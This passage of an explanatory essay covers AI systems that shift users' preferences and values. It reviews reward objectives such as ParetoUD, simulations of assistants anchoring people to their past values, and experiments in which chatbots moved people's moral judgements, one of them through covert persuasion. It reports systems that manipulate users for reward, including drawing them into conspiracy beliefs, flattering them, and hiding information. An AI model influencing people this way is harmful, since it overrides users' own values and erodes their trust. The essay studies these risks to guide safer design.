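Recommender systems trained to maximise total clicks over time come close to Bob's case, because each click reflects the user's outlook at that moment. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours AI models that learn what each user wants, but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system's objectives gradually become the user's preferences. A user might then sincerely ask for whatever is profitable to sell them.

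### Whether Bob is better off

One defense of what the system does to Bob is that he may be better off, since after one bad step he gets 100 at every step instead of 10. This assumes that scores under his two outlooks are on the same scale, which is as doubtful here as it was for Giang's two selves.

The longer the change would last, the lower Bob would have to score the first step under his ordinary outlook to prevent it. Over ten steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns 800 and leaving him alone earns 100. To prevent the change, he would have to score the first step below −800. But he could then raise his scores under the conspiracy outlook in response, and there would be no reason for the escalation to stop.

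In another of the paper's examples, the system's influence is harder to defend. Under a person's first outlook, the system scores 5 for doing nothing and 0 for influencing them. Under their second, it scores 25 and 20. The person prefers the system to do nothing under both outlooks, and by the same margin. But influencing them moves them to the second outlook, where every score is higher. Over three steps, doing nothing scores 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system therefore changes the person in a way they don't want under either outlook.

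### Longer and shorter horizons

Bob is safe if the system looks only two steps ahead, but he may not be over a longer horizon. Carroll and colleagues study simple cases with two outlooks, no chance events and a change that can't be undone. They prove that a system scored by the person's current outlook will make the change if its horizon is long enough and the average reward per step is higher after the change than it could ever be without it. The system loses reward only once, when it makes the change, so the continuing gains eventually outweigh the loss.

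But some influence raises the score immediately. A misleading headline gets a click now and makes the reader trust the site less later, so a system that optimizes only for the next step will choose it. YouTube explored longer time horizons partly to avoid clickbait. However, a longer horizon also lets a system find slower kinds of influence, such as building up a compulsive viewing habit.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by how long it predicted the user would keep watching in that session. Carroll and colleagues show that such a system, though its choices look short-sighted, ends up with the same policy as one that plans for the whole session if engineers keep retraining it on its own results and its predictions are accurate enough.

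### Derek and the outlook he started with

If scoring a system by a person's current preferences rewards it for changing them, developers could instead score it only by preferences recorded at the start. The system would then seem to gain nothing by changing the person's preferences. The case of Derek, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, shows why this can fail.

Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate the life and score every step of it at −10. But a poet's life scores highly by his present outlook, so a system that uses only this outlook will push him into poetry and keep him there. It would do the same if his later score were −1,000, because nothing in its objective limits his misery. The system gains nothing from changing Derek's outlook,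 which is a side effect of giving him the life he wants now.

Scoring everything by Derek's final outlook is no better. The highest-scoring policy is then to keep him writing until the last step and then leave him alone. His old ambition returns, and he approves of years that he hated at the time.

Using the initial outlook can also trap people. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers record his preferences, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he recovers by chance, it will draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's preferences while he endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, and keeps encouraging those ways of thinking after he would otherwise have begun to question them. Recording the preferences again every few months might not help, because a person kept in one outlook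 will probably report the same preferences each time.

### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, several of which resemble methods that developers already use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots, people read a model's answers and say which they prefer. Because people judge the answers after reading them, Carroll and colleagues liken this to scoring by the final outlook. They say it can reward a chatbot for flattering people or hiding information from them.

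| Objective | Whose values count | What the system does | Flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's outlook at each step | Converts Bob if the horizon is longer than two steps | Rewards moving people to outlooks that give high scores |
| Final reward | The outlook at the end, applied to every step | Converts Bob even with a one-step horizon | Ignores every earlier self |
| Initial reward | The outlook at the start, applied to every step | Makes Derek a poet, and keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one | Locks in early preferences and can cause misery |
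| Natural shifts reward | The outlooks the person would have had without the system | Leaves Bob alone but makes Derek a poet | Can't help people improve on the course they were already on |
| Constrained real-time reward | The outlook at each step, provided the system doesn't alter how it develops | Does nothing in most of the examples | Rules out any help with changing |
| Myopic reward | The present outlook, one step ahead | Shows clickbait and makes Derek a poet | Is less capable and still influences people |
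| Privileged reward | One outlook that the designers consider correct | Depends on their choice | Needs a moral judgement, and can still lead away from the chosen outlook |
| ParetoUD | Every outlook the person could reach | Leaves Bob, Derek and others as they are | Often permits only inaction |

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is one example of a privileged reward. Derek's case shows that even choosing the correct outlook might not be enough. If the designers decided that his ambition was his true outlook, the system would still turn him into someone who hated poetry.

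Derek's case also shows that the objectives differ in more than how cautious they are. Real-time reward does badly in Bob's case, but a system trained on it leaves Derek alone, because his unhappiness as a poet would lower the system's score as soon as it began.

### When every outlook has a veto

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if it scores at least as high as the system doing nothing under every outlook the person could reach. From the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved under any outlook without making it worse under another. This avoids comparing scores between outlooks, because policies are only compared within each outlook's own scale.

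The rule allows some influence. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The system can persuade Taylor to choose either career, and Taylor will then be glad of it and prefer it to the other. Staying stuck would be the worst result under every outlook Taylor could have, so the rule lets the system persuade Taylor either way. It doesn't help the system choose between the two careers.

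Bob's case shows why the rule so often permits nothing but inaction. Under his ordinary outlook, each step scores 10 if the system leaves him alone and −100 if it doesn't, so showing him even one conspiracy theory lowers the total by 110. Every policy except inaction therefore fails the rule. The same happens whenever being left alone scores best under even one reachable outlook.

The rule also counts outlooks that only the system could bring about, so a system with more power over people has to satisfy more possible versions of them, including some that would exist only if it manipulated them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if inaction is the only policy that passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

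### When the person asks to be changed

Carroll and colleagues accept that some systems, such as tutors and therapy chatbots, are mainly meant to influence people. In their clearest example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but once energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even at those times.

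Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but would be happy for it to nudge Diana. No objective that uses only the scores can do both, so whoever builds the system also has to use something else, such as the judgement that exercise is good for Diana or that conspiracy theories are false. A trainer that used only her initial outlook would always nudge her if she had installed it after a run, and never if she had installed it on the sofa.

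Giang's request illustrates how several of the objectives would treat a person who wants new values. Suppose an AI assistant can fill his evenings for two years with serious reading, joking company, or silly videos. Without the assistant, he would spend them on serious reading. As in the figures invented earlier, he now gives 6 to a year of reading and 3 to a year of company, but after a year of company he would give company 7. Suppose also that he now gives the videos 0, but would give them 15 after a year of watching them.

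| What fills both years | Scored by his outlook now | Scored by his outlook each year | Scored by his outlook at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Joking company | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 7 = 10 | 7 + 7 = 14 |
| Silly videos | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 15 = 15 | 15 + 15 = 30 |

Giang asked for company, but he wouldn't get it under any of these scoring methods. An assistant scored by his present outlook would refuse and leave him with his books. So would one that looked only a year ahead, one that wasn't allowed to alter how his outlook developed, and one that gave every outlook a veto. An assistant scored by his outlook each year, or at the end, would give him the videos, because he is easiest to please if he loves them.

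Part of the problem is that the scores leave out his wish to change. In the model, people can score steps but not changes in their preferences, so a wish for new preferences counts only if it raises the score of the steps that would bring them about. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest letting people score such changes directly.

Suppose that because of his wish, Giang rates a year of joking company 7 even now. An assistant scored by his present outlook would then arrange it, but might go too far, since he wanted only a little more frivolity. If he missed his books after a year, the assistant would go on booking evenings with Gail, because only his original wish would count towards its score.

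A system could also help Charlie too much. He wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks one, and he always falls one short of his target. The system can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. By his original outlook, this scores 0, up from −1, because he now drinks the two units he wanted, so a system scored by that outlook makes him anxious. But the anxious Charlie would score it at −5, because he worries and still misses his new target.

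Even the rule that gives every outlook a veto lets the system do this. Once Charlie is anxious, he stays anxious however much he drinks, so he prefers two units to one under that outlook too. None of his outlooks includes the harm of becoming anxious. Charlie might well have said no if someone had asked him whether he wanted to worry more in order to drink more.

### Limits on how far preferences may move

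Kanwal and Tran try to include preferences about change in *Constructive Alignment* (2026). They object that doing nothing always passes Carroll and colleagues' veto rule, so the rule would probably recommend doing nothing in most real situations. They think influence is unavoidable and want to govern it. They divide a person's preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and commitments to abstract values.

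In their framework, a system estimates how well a person's life is going and tries to improve it, but only in ways that satisfy certain "meta-preferences", which limit how it may change the person. They propose five:

- Inner coherence limits how much conflict the system may cause between layers, such as between a person's working hours and the family the work is for.
- Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied the person may be with what happened when they look back on it at the end.
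- Bounded influence limits how far the person's preferences may move from where they would otherwise have been.
- Epistemic integrity forbids making the person more mistaken about facts that affect what they want.
- Empowerment under uncertainty tells the system to keep the person's options open when it isn't sure what they want.

The rule about facts would help Alice if her assistant had falsely reassured her. Reflective endorsement would not help her, because it relies on the person's final outlook and she ends up satisfied. Asking the happy parent whether he is glad has the same weakness. Inner coherence might even count against Giang's request, since a serious man learning to joke may be at odds with himself for a while.

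Under bounded influence, the system compares the person's expected preferences at each step with those they would have had under a baseline policy, such as leaving them alone. The difference may never exceed a cap, and the sum of the differences over all the steps may not exceed a budget. Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits how far the person's preferences can be from the baseline at any step.

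The budget has an odd effect on people who want a lasting change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Giang's taste for frivolity would stay at 20 out of 100 if the assistant left him alone, that the cap is 10, and that the budget is 150.

| Change | Weeks away from the baseline | Distance each week | Total | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and lasting, from 20 to 25 | 40 | 5 | 200 | No |
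| Large and brief, from 20 to 30 and back | 10 | 10 | 100 | Yes |

Giang asked for the small change, and over a long enough period it would exceed any fixed budget. Such a budget is a sensible protection against manipulation, but it suits someone who asked for the change poorly. The designers could avoid the problem by choosing another baseline. Kanwal and Tran say that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. If the baseline were Giang's evenings with Gail, an assistant that changed him as much as she would have would use none of its budget. But someone would then have to decide that Gail's influence is the right standard.

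Kanwal and Tran leave open the baseline, the limits and how to measure preferences, and say that each involves a moral judgement. They also admit that comparing people with how they would have been without the system doesn't suit cases such as addiction, where leaving the person alone may be the worse choice. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) similarly argues that human values don't provide a single fixed target for AI systems. It recommends judging a system against a stated target that people can test. That would show whether Giang's assistant had kept to its limits, but not whether those limits were right.

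### A simulated population tied to its past

People's values also change because the society around them does. In July 2026, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind published *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, which simulates what might happen if everyone had a personal assistant that learned their values from their past. The simulation included 1,000 people and usually ran for 10,000 steps. Each person's values were represented as a point in a 60-dimensional space.

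At every step, a person's values move slightly at random, towards those of their neighbours, and towards whichever values currently work best in their society. The assistant keeps a running average of the person's past values and pulls them back towards it. Tomašev and colleagues call the strength of this pull "alignment strength", though they note that the term usually means something else. The values that work best drift over time and sometimes jump, and people do better the closer their own values are to them. People also hand some tasks to their assistants, which act on the running average.

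Populations with a stronger pull towards the past did worse, and they also took longer to recover after a sudden change in society. In one run with an extreme change, a population with a weak pull recovered quickly, while one with a strong pull stayed badly adapted.

Tomašev and colleagues also derived a formula for one person and one assistant when the best values drift at a constant speed. The distance by which the person eventually lags behind is

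lag = *v* × (α + λ) / (λ × *w*)

where *v* is the speed of the drift, α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly the assistant updates its record, and *w* is how quickly the person learns from their surroundings. In most of the simulations, *v* was 0.002, λ was 0.1 and *w* was 0.05. With no pull, the lag is 0.04. With the default pull of 0.1 it doubles to 0.08, and with a pull of 0.4 it is 0.2. If the assistant updates its record five times as fast, the lag at that strongest pull falls to about 0.07.

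The person may not notice any of this. The distance between their values and the assistant's record settles at *v*/λ, or 0.02 with these figures, however strong the pull is. The assistant still seems to understand them, so they keep using it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap" and show that it is harder to escape if the assistant flatters its user. If a society's norms depend partly on what its members value, a strong pull also slows change in the society itself.

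They connect this with Pettigrew's weighted average. An assistant that learns only from what a person used to value gives all the weight to past selves. To correct this, they propose weakening the pull when a person has fallen behind their society, while also updating the record faster.

The main finding is partly built into the model. People in the model do well by matching the values that suit their society, so anything that slows their adjustment has to make them worse off. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a society can change for the worse, for example by eroding human rights, and that an attachment to old values might then protect people. Their remedy would also need a way to measure how far a person had fallen behind. An assistant built this way would help Giang become more like his joking friends, but it would equally help someone else become more like neighbours who were turning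 cruel.

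## How far AI assistants already shift what users value

Bob and the simulated population are invented, so they can't show whether real assistants change what people care about. Researchers have started looking for such changes in ordinary conversations and in experiments with widely used chatbots.

### Users who ask for moral verdicts

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed about 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which develops Claude. Under the paper's definition, a conversation disempowers people if it makes their beliefs less accurate, makes their value judgements inauthentic, or leads them to act against their values.

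Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could mislead this person about whether endangered species live there. It could also get the facts right but gradually press the person, without their noticing, into thinking that economic needs should come first. Sharma and colleagues call the second result a distortion of value judgement.

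A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the study mostly measured the potential for distortion, meaning how far users handed their moral judgements to the assistant. Language models rated the conversations to protect privacy. One model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as requests for help with code, and a more capable one graded the remaining 110,000 or so. The frequencies below come from Anthropic's own summary of the study.

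| Potential for distortion | What the conversation is like | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| None | The assistant offers several perspectives and helps users work out what they think | The rest |
| Mild | Users sometimes ask for its opinion on a moral question but keep the final say | About 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | Users regularly rely on it to tell them what is right or wrong | About 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Users systematically hand over their moral judgement, and may say they trust the assistant's more | About 1 in 2,100 |

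The severe cases are rare, but 100 million conversations a day would include about 48,000 of them. In the moderate and severe cases, the assistant most often judged someone's character, for example by calling a user's partner "toxic". Nearly all these users had asked for a judgement, and few disputed it.

### Why moral learning does not count

Sharma and colleagues told the rating models not to treat every change of values as a distortion. A change counts as moral learning if the user thinks an idea over, accepts it and feels the new view is their own. Helping people put their existing values into words isn't distortion either. People normally refine their values through reflection and conversation, and the worry is only that an assistant's values might replace the user's. Like the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, Sharma and colleagues think each person has to discover their own values.

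The researchers also looked for distortions that had actually happened. They counted a case only if the user adopted a value because of the assistant, then regretted it and blamed the assistant in the same conversation. They found none in the main sample but warn that this is weak evidence, since people may regret a change much later or never notice it.

Because the rule depends on later approval, Beth would count as a moral learner after her brainwashing. If Claude helped Giang enjoy frivolity, the conversation would count as learning or distortion depending on whether he later regretted the change and blamed Claude.

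Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average. An assistant trained only to earn thumbs up would therefore have an influence incentive of the kind Carroll and colleagues describe, or at least a reason to keep giving verdicts.

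Conversations that a classifier flagged as containing an actual distortion of value judgement got fewer thumbs up than average. This result is shaky because Sharma and colleagues had found no clear example to check the classifier against. It also follows partly from how the classifier worked, because it looked for regret, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to rate it well.

Many developers train assistants using a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer, rather than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the one a preference model scored highest. The selected answers were about as likely to be disempowering as the others, so the preference model did little to encourage or discourage the behaviour.

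### Ten minutes with a thinking partner

Transcripts can't show whether a conversation changed anyone's values, because nobody measured those values before it began. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured the values of 200 adults in the United States beforehand. Each participant read three real dilemmas that other people had posted online, such as whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner wants to stay. After each dilemma, they wrote advice and filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

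Nobody had help with the first or third dilemma. For the second, 150 people talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about it. The researchers instructed the chatbots to act as thinking partners and never to recommend a decision or argue for any value.

The questionnaire groups values into openness to change, self-enhancement (such as achievement and power), conservation (such as security and tradition) and self-transcendence (concern for other people and nature). Someone who rates everything 5 out of 6 has the same priorities as someone who rates everything 3, so the researchers first subtracted each person's average rating. They then calculated

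personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) / 2

The weights reflect the number of questions in each group. A positive score means a person prioritizes personal concerns over social ones.

All the groups started slightly below zero on personal focus. After the conversations, it had risen by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than in the group that read the fixed text (*d* = 0.37 to 0.51), with similar effects for all three chatbots. Self-enhancement rose by 0.54 to 0.59 relative to the readers, which accounts for roughly 0.23 to 0.25 of the total shift. People's raw ratings of concern for others changed little, but they had come to care more about achievement and power relative to everything else.

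By the third dilemma, only minutes later, the difference between the groups had almost disappeared. But a brief shift can matter if someone makes a lasting decision during it. For example, Aneri might ask a chatbot about two job offers, accept one that evening, and return to her usual priorities by morning.

Participants' opinions of the chatbots did not predict how far their values moved, so an assistant may influence users who dislike it as much as users who like it. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the direction of the shift may come from the chatbots, since other researchers have found that they tend to express the priorities of Western, educated and wealthy societies. The experiment did not test this explanation.

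The conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than reading the text, so the extra time spent thinking may have caused some of the shift. The participants were advising strangers, and people with a stake in the decision might be harder to influence, or might talk for longer and shift more.

### Answers that change anyway

Rahman and colleagues needed the readers for comparison because people's answers to moral questions vary even when nobody is trying to influence them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in *Moral Change or Noise?* They asked people to choose which of two imagined patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including the patients' dependent children, past drinking and years on the waiting list.

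Participants made 60 such choices in each session, and six pairs came up twice every time. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard.

This makes it difficult to measure an assistant's influence without a comparison group. Suppose 100 people discuss one of these pairs with a chatbot and 18 then change their answer. If 12 would have changed it anyway, the conversation accounts for only about 6 of the changes, and there is no way to tell which people it influenced.

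Keswani and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature in each session. About half of the participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and taken shortcuts, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. An AI system that learned from their choices should ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second, but the choices look the same in both.

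Another 153 people gave inconsistent answers and also kept changing the weights. They may have considered each pair afresh, or answered carelessly. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't settle such questions, and that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons. Similarly, an assistant that only saw Giang spend two evenings joking could not tell whether his values had changed or he was just too tired to read.

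### Chatbots that take a moral position

A chatbot can have a longer effect when it argues for something. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that was secretly trying to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral topics. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the acts again.

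| What the chatbot did | Before | Just after | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Kept to neutral topics (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues write that the effect grew over the two weeks, but the ratings at the end did not differ significantly from those just after the conversations. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that the effect lasted. Regression to the mean would also move ratings in the direction the chatbot pushed, but the researchers report that further analyses ruled it out as the explanation.

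Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, from which Teng and colleagues infer that participants did not notice the persuasion. It is less clear that participants' values changed. Someone can judge one manager less harshly and still care about fairness as much as before, and participants' views on how severely to punish the acts did not shift consistently.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five influenced people even when it came without a reason. If so, some users are deferring to ChatGPT, and their new opinion is poor evidence that they have learned anything.

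### People who want to reflect or improve

Many people use chatbots to think something through. Researchers have built tools for this, but they have usually measured something other than a change of values. *Reflecti-Mate* (2026) compared two chatbots that asked people questions about a personal decision, and had users rate how well each one deepened their reflection. *AI and My Values* (2026) studied how people reacted to a portrait of their values that an AI system had drawn from several weeks of chats with them. Each person spent two hours examining the portrait. Such a portrait might help someone like Giang notice how serious he sounds.

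Studies of self-improvement have concentrated on well-being. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial that measured well-being among users of a coaching app at three American colleges. Sharma and colleagues mention two randomised trials from 2025, led by Hannah Rose Kirk and Lennart Luettgau, on sustained use of AI for conversation or personal advice. Neither found a discernible long-term benefit to psychological health or well-being, though Luettgau's participants readily followed the advice.

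Regular use may also change whom people want to confide in. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Before and after, they said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI or a human. The conversations shifted these preferences even when people had not chosen to seek emotional support. Someone who used a chatbot to become a better friend might therefore take fewer troubles to their friends.

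### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests whether an assistant can produce a lasting change in values that the user asked for. Rahman and colleagues measured a shift in values, but participants had not asked for it and it did not last. Teng and colleagues found a change that lasted two weeks, but the chatbot determined the direction. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) also tested people two weeks after they had discussed 20 dilemmas with a chatbot, but the researchers assigned each person one of two chatbots with different moral outlooks. Participants in the PEACH trial chose the direction themselves, but the change was in personality traits, not values.

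Such a change may be possible. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment that Sharon Arieli and colleagues ran without AI, in which a 30-minute exercise designed to strengthen people's concern for others still had a detectable effect four weeks later.

A trial of such a change could follow Asselmann and colleagues' recommendations for coaching studies. Participants would name the value they wanted to change, and the researchers would randomly assign some of them to an assistant. The researchers would also have to measure values several times beforehand, to learn how much each person's answers vary without the assistant. For someone with Giang's request, they could later ask his friends whether he jokes more, and ask him whether he still thinks joking is a waste of time.

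## What an AI assistant should do when asked to help

Even if a trial showed that an assistant could give people the values they asked for, developers would still have to decide how it should respond to each request. For example, Nadia, a solicitor who works most evenings, might type "help me stop caring about my career". Tom, who lives abroad and phones his parents once a month, might type "help me stop feeling guilty about my family".

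Nadia and Tom are invented, and their messages leave out a lot. Nadia may be exhausted, bitter because her firm promoted someone else, or sure after years of thought that she has been living for the wrong things. Tom's parents may be healthy and demanding, or they may be frail, with his sister doing all the caring.

### Doing what the person asks now

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI systems on human feedback, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a system has "intent alignment" if it is trying to do what people want it to do. In Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), an assistant that mistakenly buys apples for someone who prefers oranges still counts as aligned, because it was trying to get what the person wanted. The assistant should ask first if the choice seems important enough. It can also make moral and psychological mistakes and still be aligned.

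An assistant like this would probably ask Nadia whether she wants to lose her ambition or just stop reading email at midnight, then help with whichever she chose. It would look for ways to ease Tom's guilt, and would consider his sister's situation only as far as Tom wanted to be fair to her.

Christiano has also argued for corrigibility, which means that people can correct a system and that it helps them do so. Correction works well for fruit, since someone who prefers oranges will complain about the apples, but it works badly for Nadia because the assistant will have changed her by the time she could complain in a year. If the assistant does too little, she will still care and ask for more, but if it does too much, she may see nothing wrong.

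Mistakes that weaken a value too much therefore add up, because only mistakes in the other direction get corrected. Suppose Nadia's concern for her career stands at 5 out of 10, where she wants it to stay, and the assistant keeps coaching her every month. Half the time it lowers her concern one point too far, and she accepts the new level as normal. The other half, it leaves her concern one point too high, and she has it corrected. On average she would stop caring entirely after about ten months, although the assistant never aimed below the level she wanted. Tom has the same problem, because he would need the guilt he loses to notice that he had lost too much of it.

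Christiano could reply that his definition is narrow on purpose. He separates alignment from problems such as "understanding what humans want" and "solving philosophy", so he doesn't have to claim that trying to do what Nadia wants is enough to do her good. Nadia could protect herself by writing down at the start how much she still wants to care and telling the assistant to stop there. But if she later tells it to delete that limit, the instruction to do what the user wants doesn't settle which request to follow, because she was the user both times.

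### Whether the assistant needs to be good at philosophy

Whatever the developers have the assistant do at that moment will favour somebody.

| What the assistant does | Whose values it favours |
|---|---|
| Deletes the limit | Nadia's later values |
| Keeps to the limit | The values she had when she set it |
| Refuses from the start to help people care less about things | The values she asked to change |
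| Does what most users would approve of | Other people's |

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, thinks AI developers underrate such problems. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai (2019) argued that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. People could answer them before building powerful AI, build AI that reasons well about philosophy, or find a safe way to postpone the questions. Dai was writing about the future of humanity, but the argument also applies to a single solicitor, because an assistant that can't reason about whose values count will act on whatever answer its training happened to give it.

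Helping Tom also takes some philosophical skill. His guilt may be a correct judgement that he is neglecting people he owes something to, or it may be a habit his parents taught him. To tell which, the assistant needs at least a rough view of what adult children owe their parents.

But nobody knows how to test for this skill. Nothing can check an argument about what Tom owes his mother the way a computer can check a mathematical proof. Dai has warned that AI systems sincerely trying to help could produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Nadia, who wants to be talked out of her ambition, would be easy to persuade. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Dai, discusses whether the wisdom of AI systems will lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

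People who grade models' answers disagree about philosophy, and a model that learns from their ratings could learn to sound wise without being wise. Optimists expect models to learn philosophy as they learn other subjects, from existing writing and from these ratings. They also expect people to notice an incompetent model and not rely on it, which may be true when its mistakes are glaring.

*A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* raises the worry that an AI system with better philosophical judgement than humans would have less reason to accept correction from them. One possible answer is to build assistants that have no philosophical views of their own to act on but can still help people think. Such an assistant could explain the arguments about Nadia's two selves and leave the decision to her. If competence means recognising an open question and not answering it for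 her, as a good friend does without a theory, then it seems reasonable to demand it of an assistant.

### Serving the values a person would keep on reflection

An assistant could instead go beyond the message and consider what Nadia or Tom would stand by after thinking it over. Kanwal and Tran come closest to this approach, since they want people to endorse, on reflection, any changes in their preferences. Their review of the research shows that a person might have a lot to reflect on.

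Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into layers, and Nadia's career could matter to her in any of them. If she cares about it because it pays the mortgage, she could change jobs without giving up that goal. Part of her attachment may come from what she has already put into her career. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people persist with a failing course of action because they have invested in it, even when they would do better to stop. An assistant could ask Nadia whether she would choose the law again if she were starting today.

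Feminist and critical race scholarship examines how unequal power shapes what people want from work and how obliged they feel to care for others. A daughter in Tom's position might feel guilty partly because her family expects daughters to do the caring. Tom's sister may be providing care for the same reason. Reflection might therefore lead a daughter to let go of some of her guilt but Tom to keep his.

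Reflection doesn't always lead to a single conclusion, and an assistant can only predict where Nadia's would lead. If it acts on that prediction, it overrides what she wants now in favor of what a hypothetical, wiser Nadia would want.

Defenders can avoid this by having the assistant raise the questions, give Nadia time to actually reflect, and then follow her own conclusion. This would at least protect people from requests they make at midnight after a bad day. It would also irritate people who have already done their thinking, including Nadia if she spent ten years arriving at her one sentence.

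### Acting as a doctor, coach or friend would

In 2024 Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued that AI systems should not be designed to satisfy people's preferences, partly because preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values. They proposed that a system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. Brian Earp and colleagues developed a similar idea in 2025. They observed that different norms govern relationships between teachers and students, siblings, and employers and employees, and asked how far such norms should apply to AI systems that act as tutors, assistants or therapists.

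People already know roughly how someone in each role would answer Nadia and Tom.

| Role | Nadia's request | Tom's request |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Asks about sleep and mood, in case she is ill or exhausted | Asks whether the guilt is out of proportion and spoils other parts of his life |
| Coach | Accepts the aim and helps her plan a life with less work in it | Accepts the aim and helps him set limits with his family |
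| Friend | May remind her that she says this every winter | May tell him to ring his mother |

These answers have the advantage of not requiring anyone to decide which self is the real one. Professions worked out their norms among people who disagreed about philosophy. Those norms also set limits. For example, a decent coach who learned that Tom's parents were going hungry would stop coaching him to feel better about it.

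But a general-purpose assistant may act as doctor, coach and friend within ten minutes, and whoever picks the role largely determines the answer. A company that wanted satisfied customers would be tempted to pick the coach, who accepts the user's aim. The user could choose instead, but Tom would probably pick the coach too.

The roles also depend on knowledge an assistant may lack. A friend can be blunt with Tom because she has met his parents. An assistant knows only what Tom types, so it would be guessing if it were as blunt. This is a real danger, since Sharma and colleagues found that assistants asked for moral verdicts often judged someone's character. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that an assistant's role is new and needs its own norms. One could be to give no verdict on people who aren't there to answer.

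### Supplying information and leaving the weighting to the person

Villiger argues that no AI system can discover how much a person's present values should count against their later ones. This suggests a modest role for the assistant, limited to finding out what happens to people who make such a change and setting out the choice clearly.

The assistant could do this with Pettigrew's weighted average. Suppose Nadia's present job is worth 6 to her whether or not her values change. A quieter job is worth 4 to her now and, going by the reports of solicitors who moved, would be worth 9 after her values change. If *w* is the weight she gives her present self, the quieter job is worth 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*), or 9 − 5*w*. It beats her present job if *w* is below 0.6. The assistant can tell her this and let her choose *w*.

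But the 9 came from the assistant. Suppose it had quoted only the happiest of the people who had left, and a fair sample would have given 7. The quieter job would then be worth 7 − 3*w*, and would be better only if *w* were below a third. If Nadia weights her two selves equally, the quieter job is worth 6.5 with the 9 and 5.5 with the 7. The assistant's choice of quotes would then have decided the matter, even though it never mentioned a weight.

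Questions can also steer people. Kanwal and Tran review decades of research in which people's stated preferences depended on whether researchers asked them to choose, rate or price the options, and on the order and wording of the questions. They conclude that asking people what they prefer helps to form the preference. Asking Nadia "What would you do with your free evenings?" could draw out different preferences from asking "What would you miss?" In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, chatbots told to recommend nothing still moved people's priorities towards achievement and power for a few minutes.

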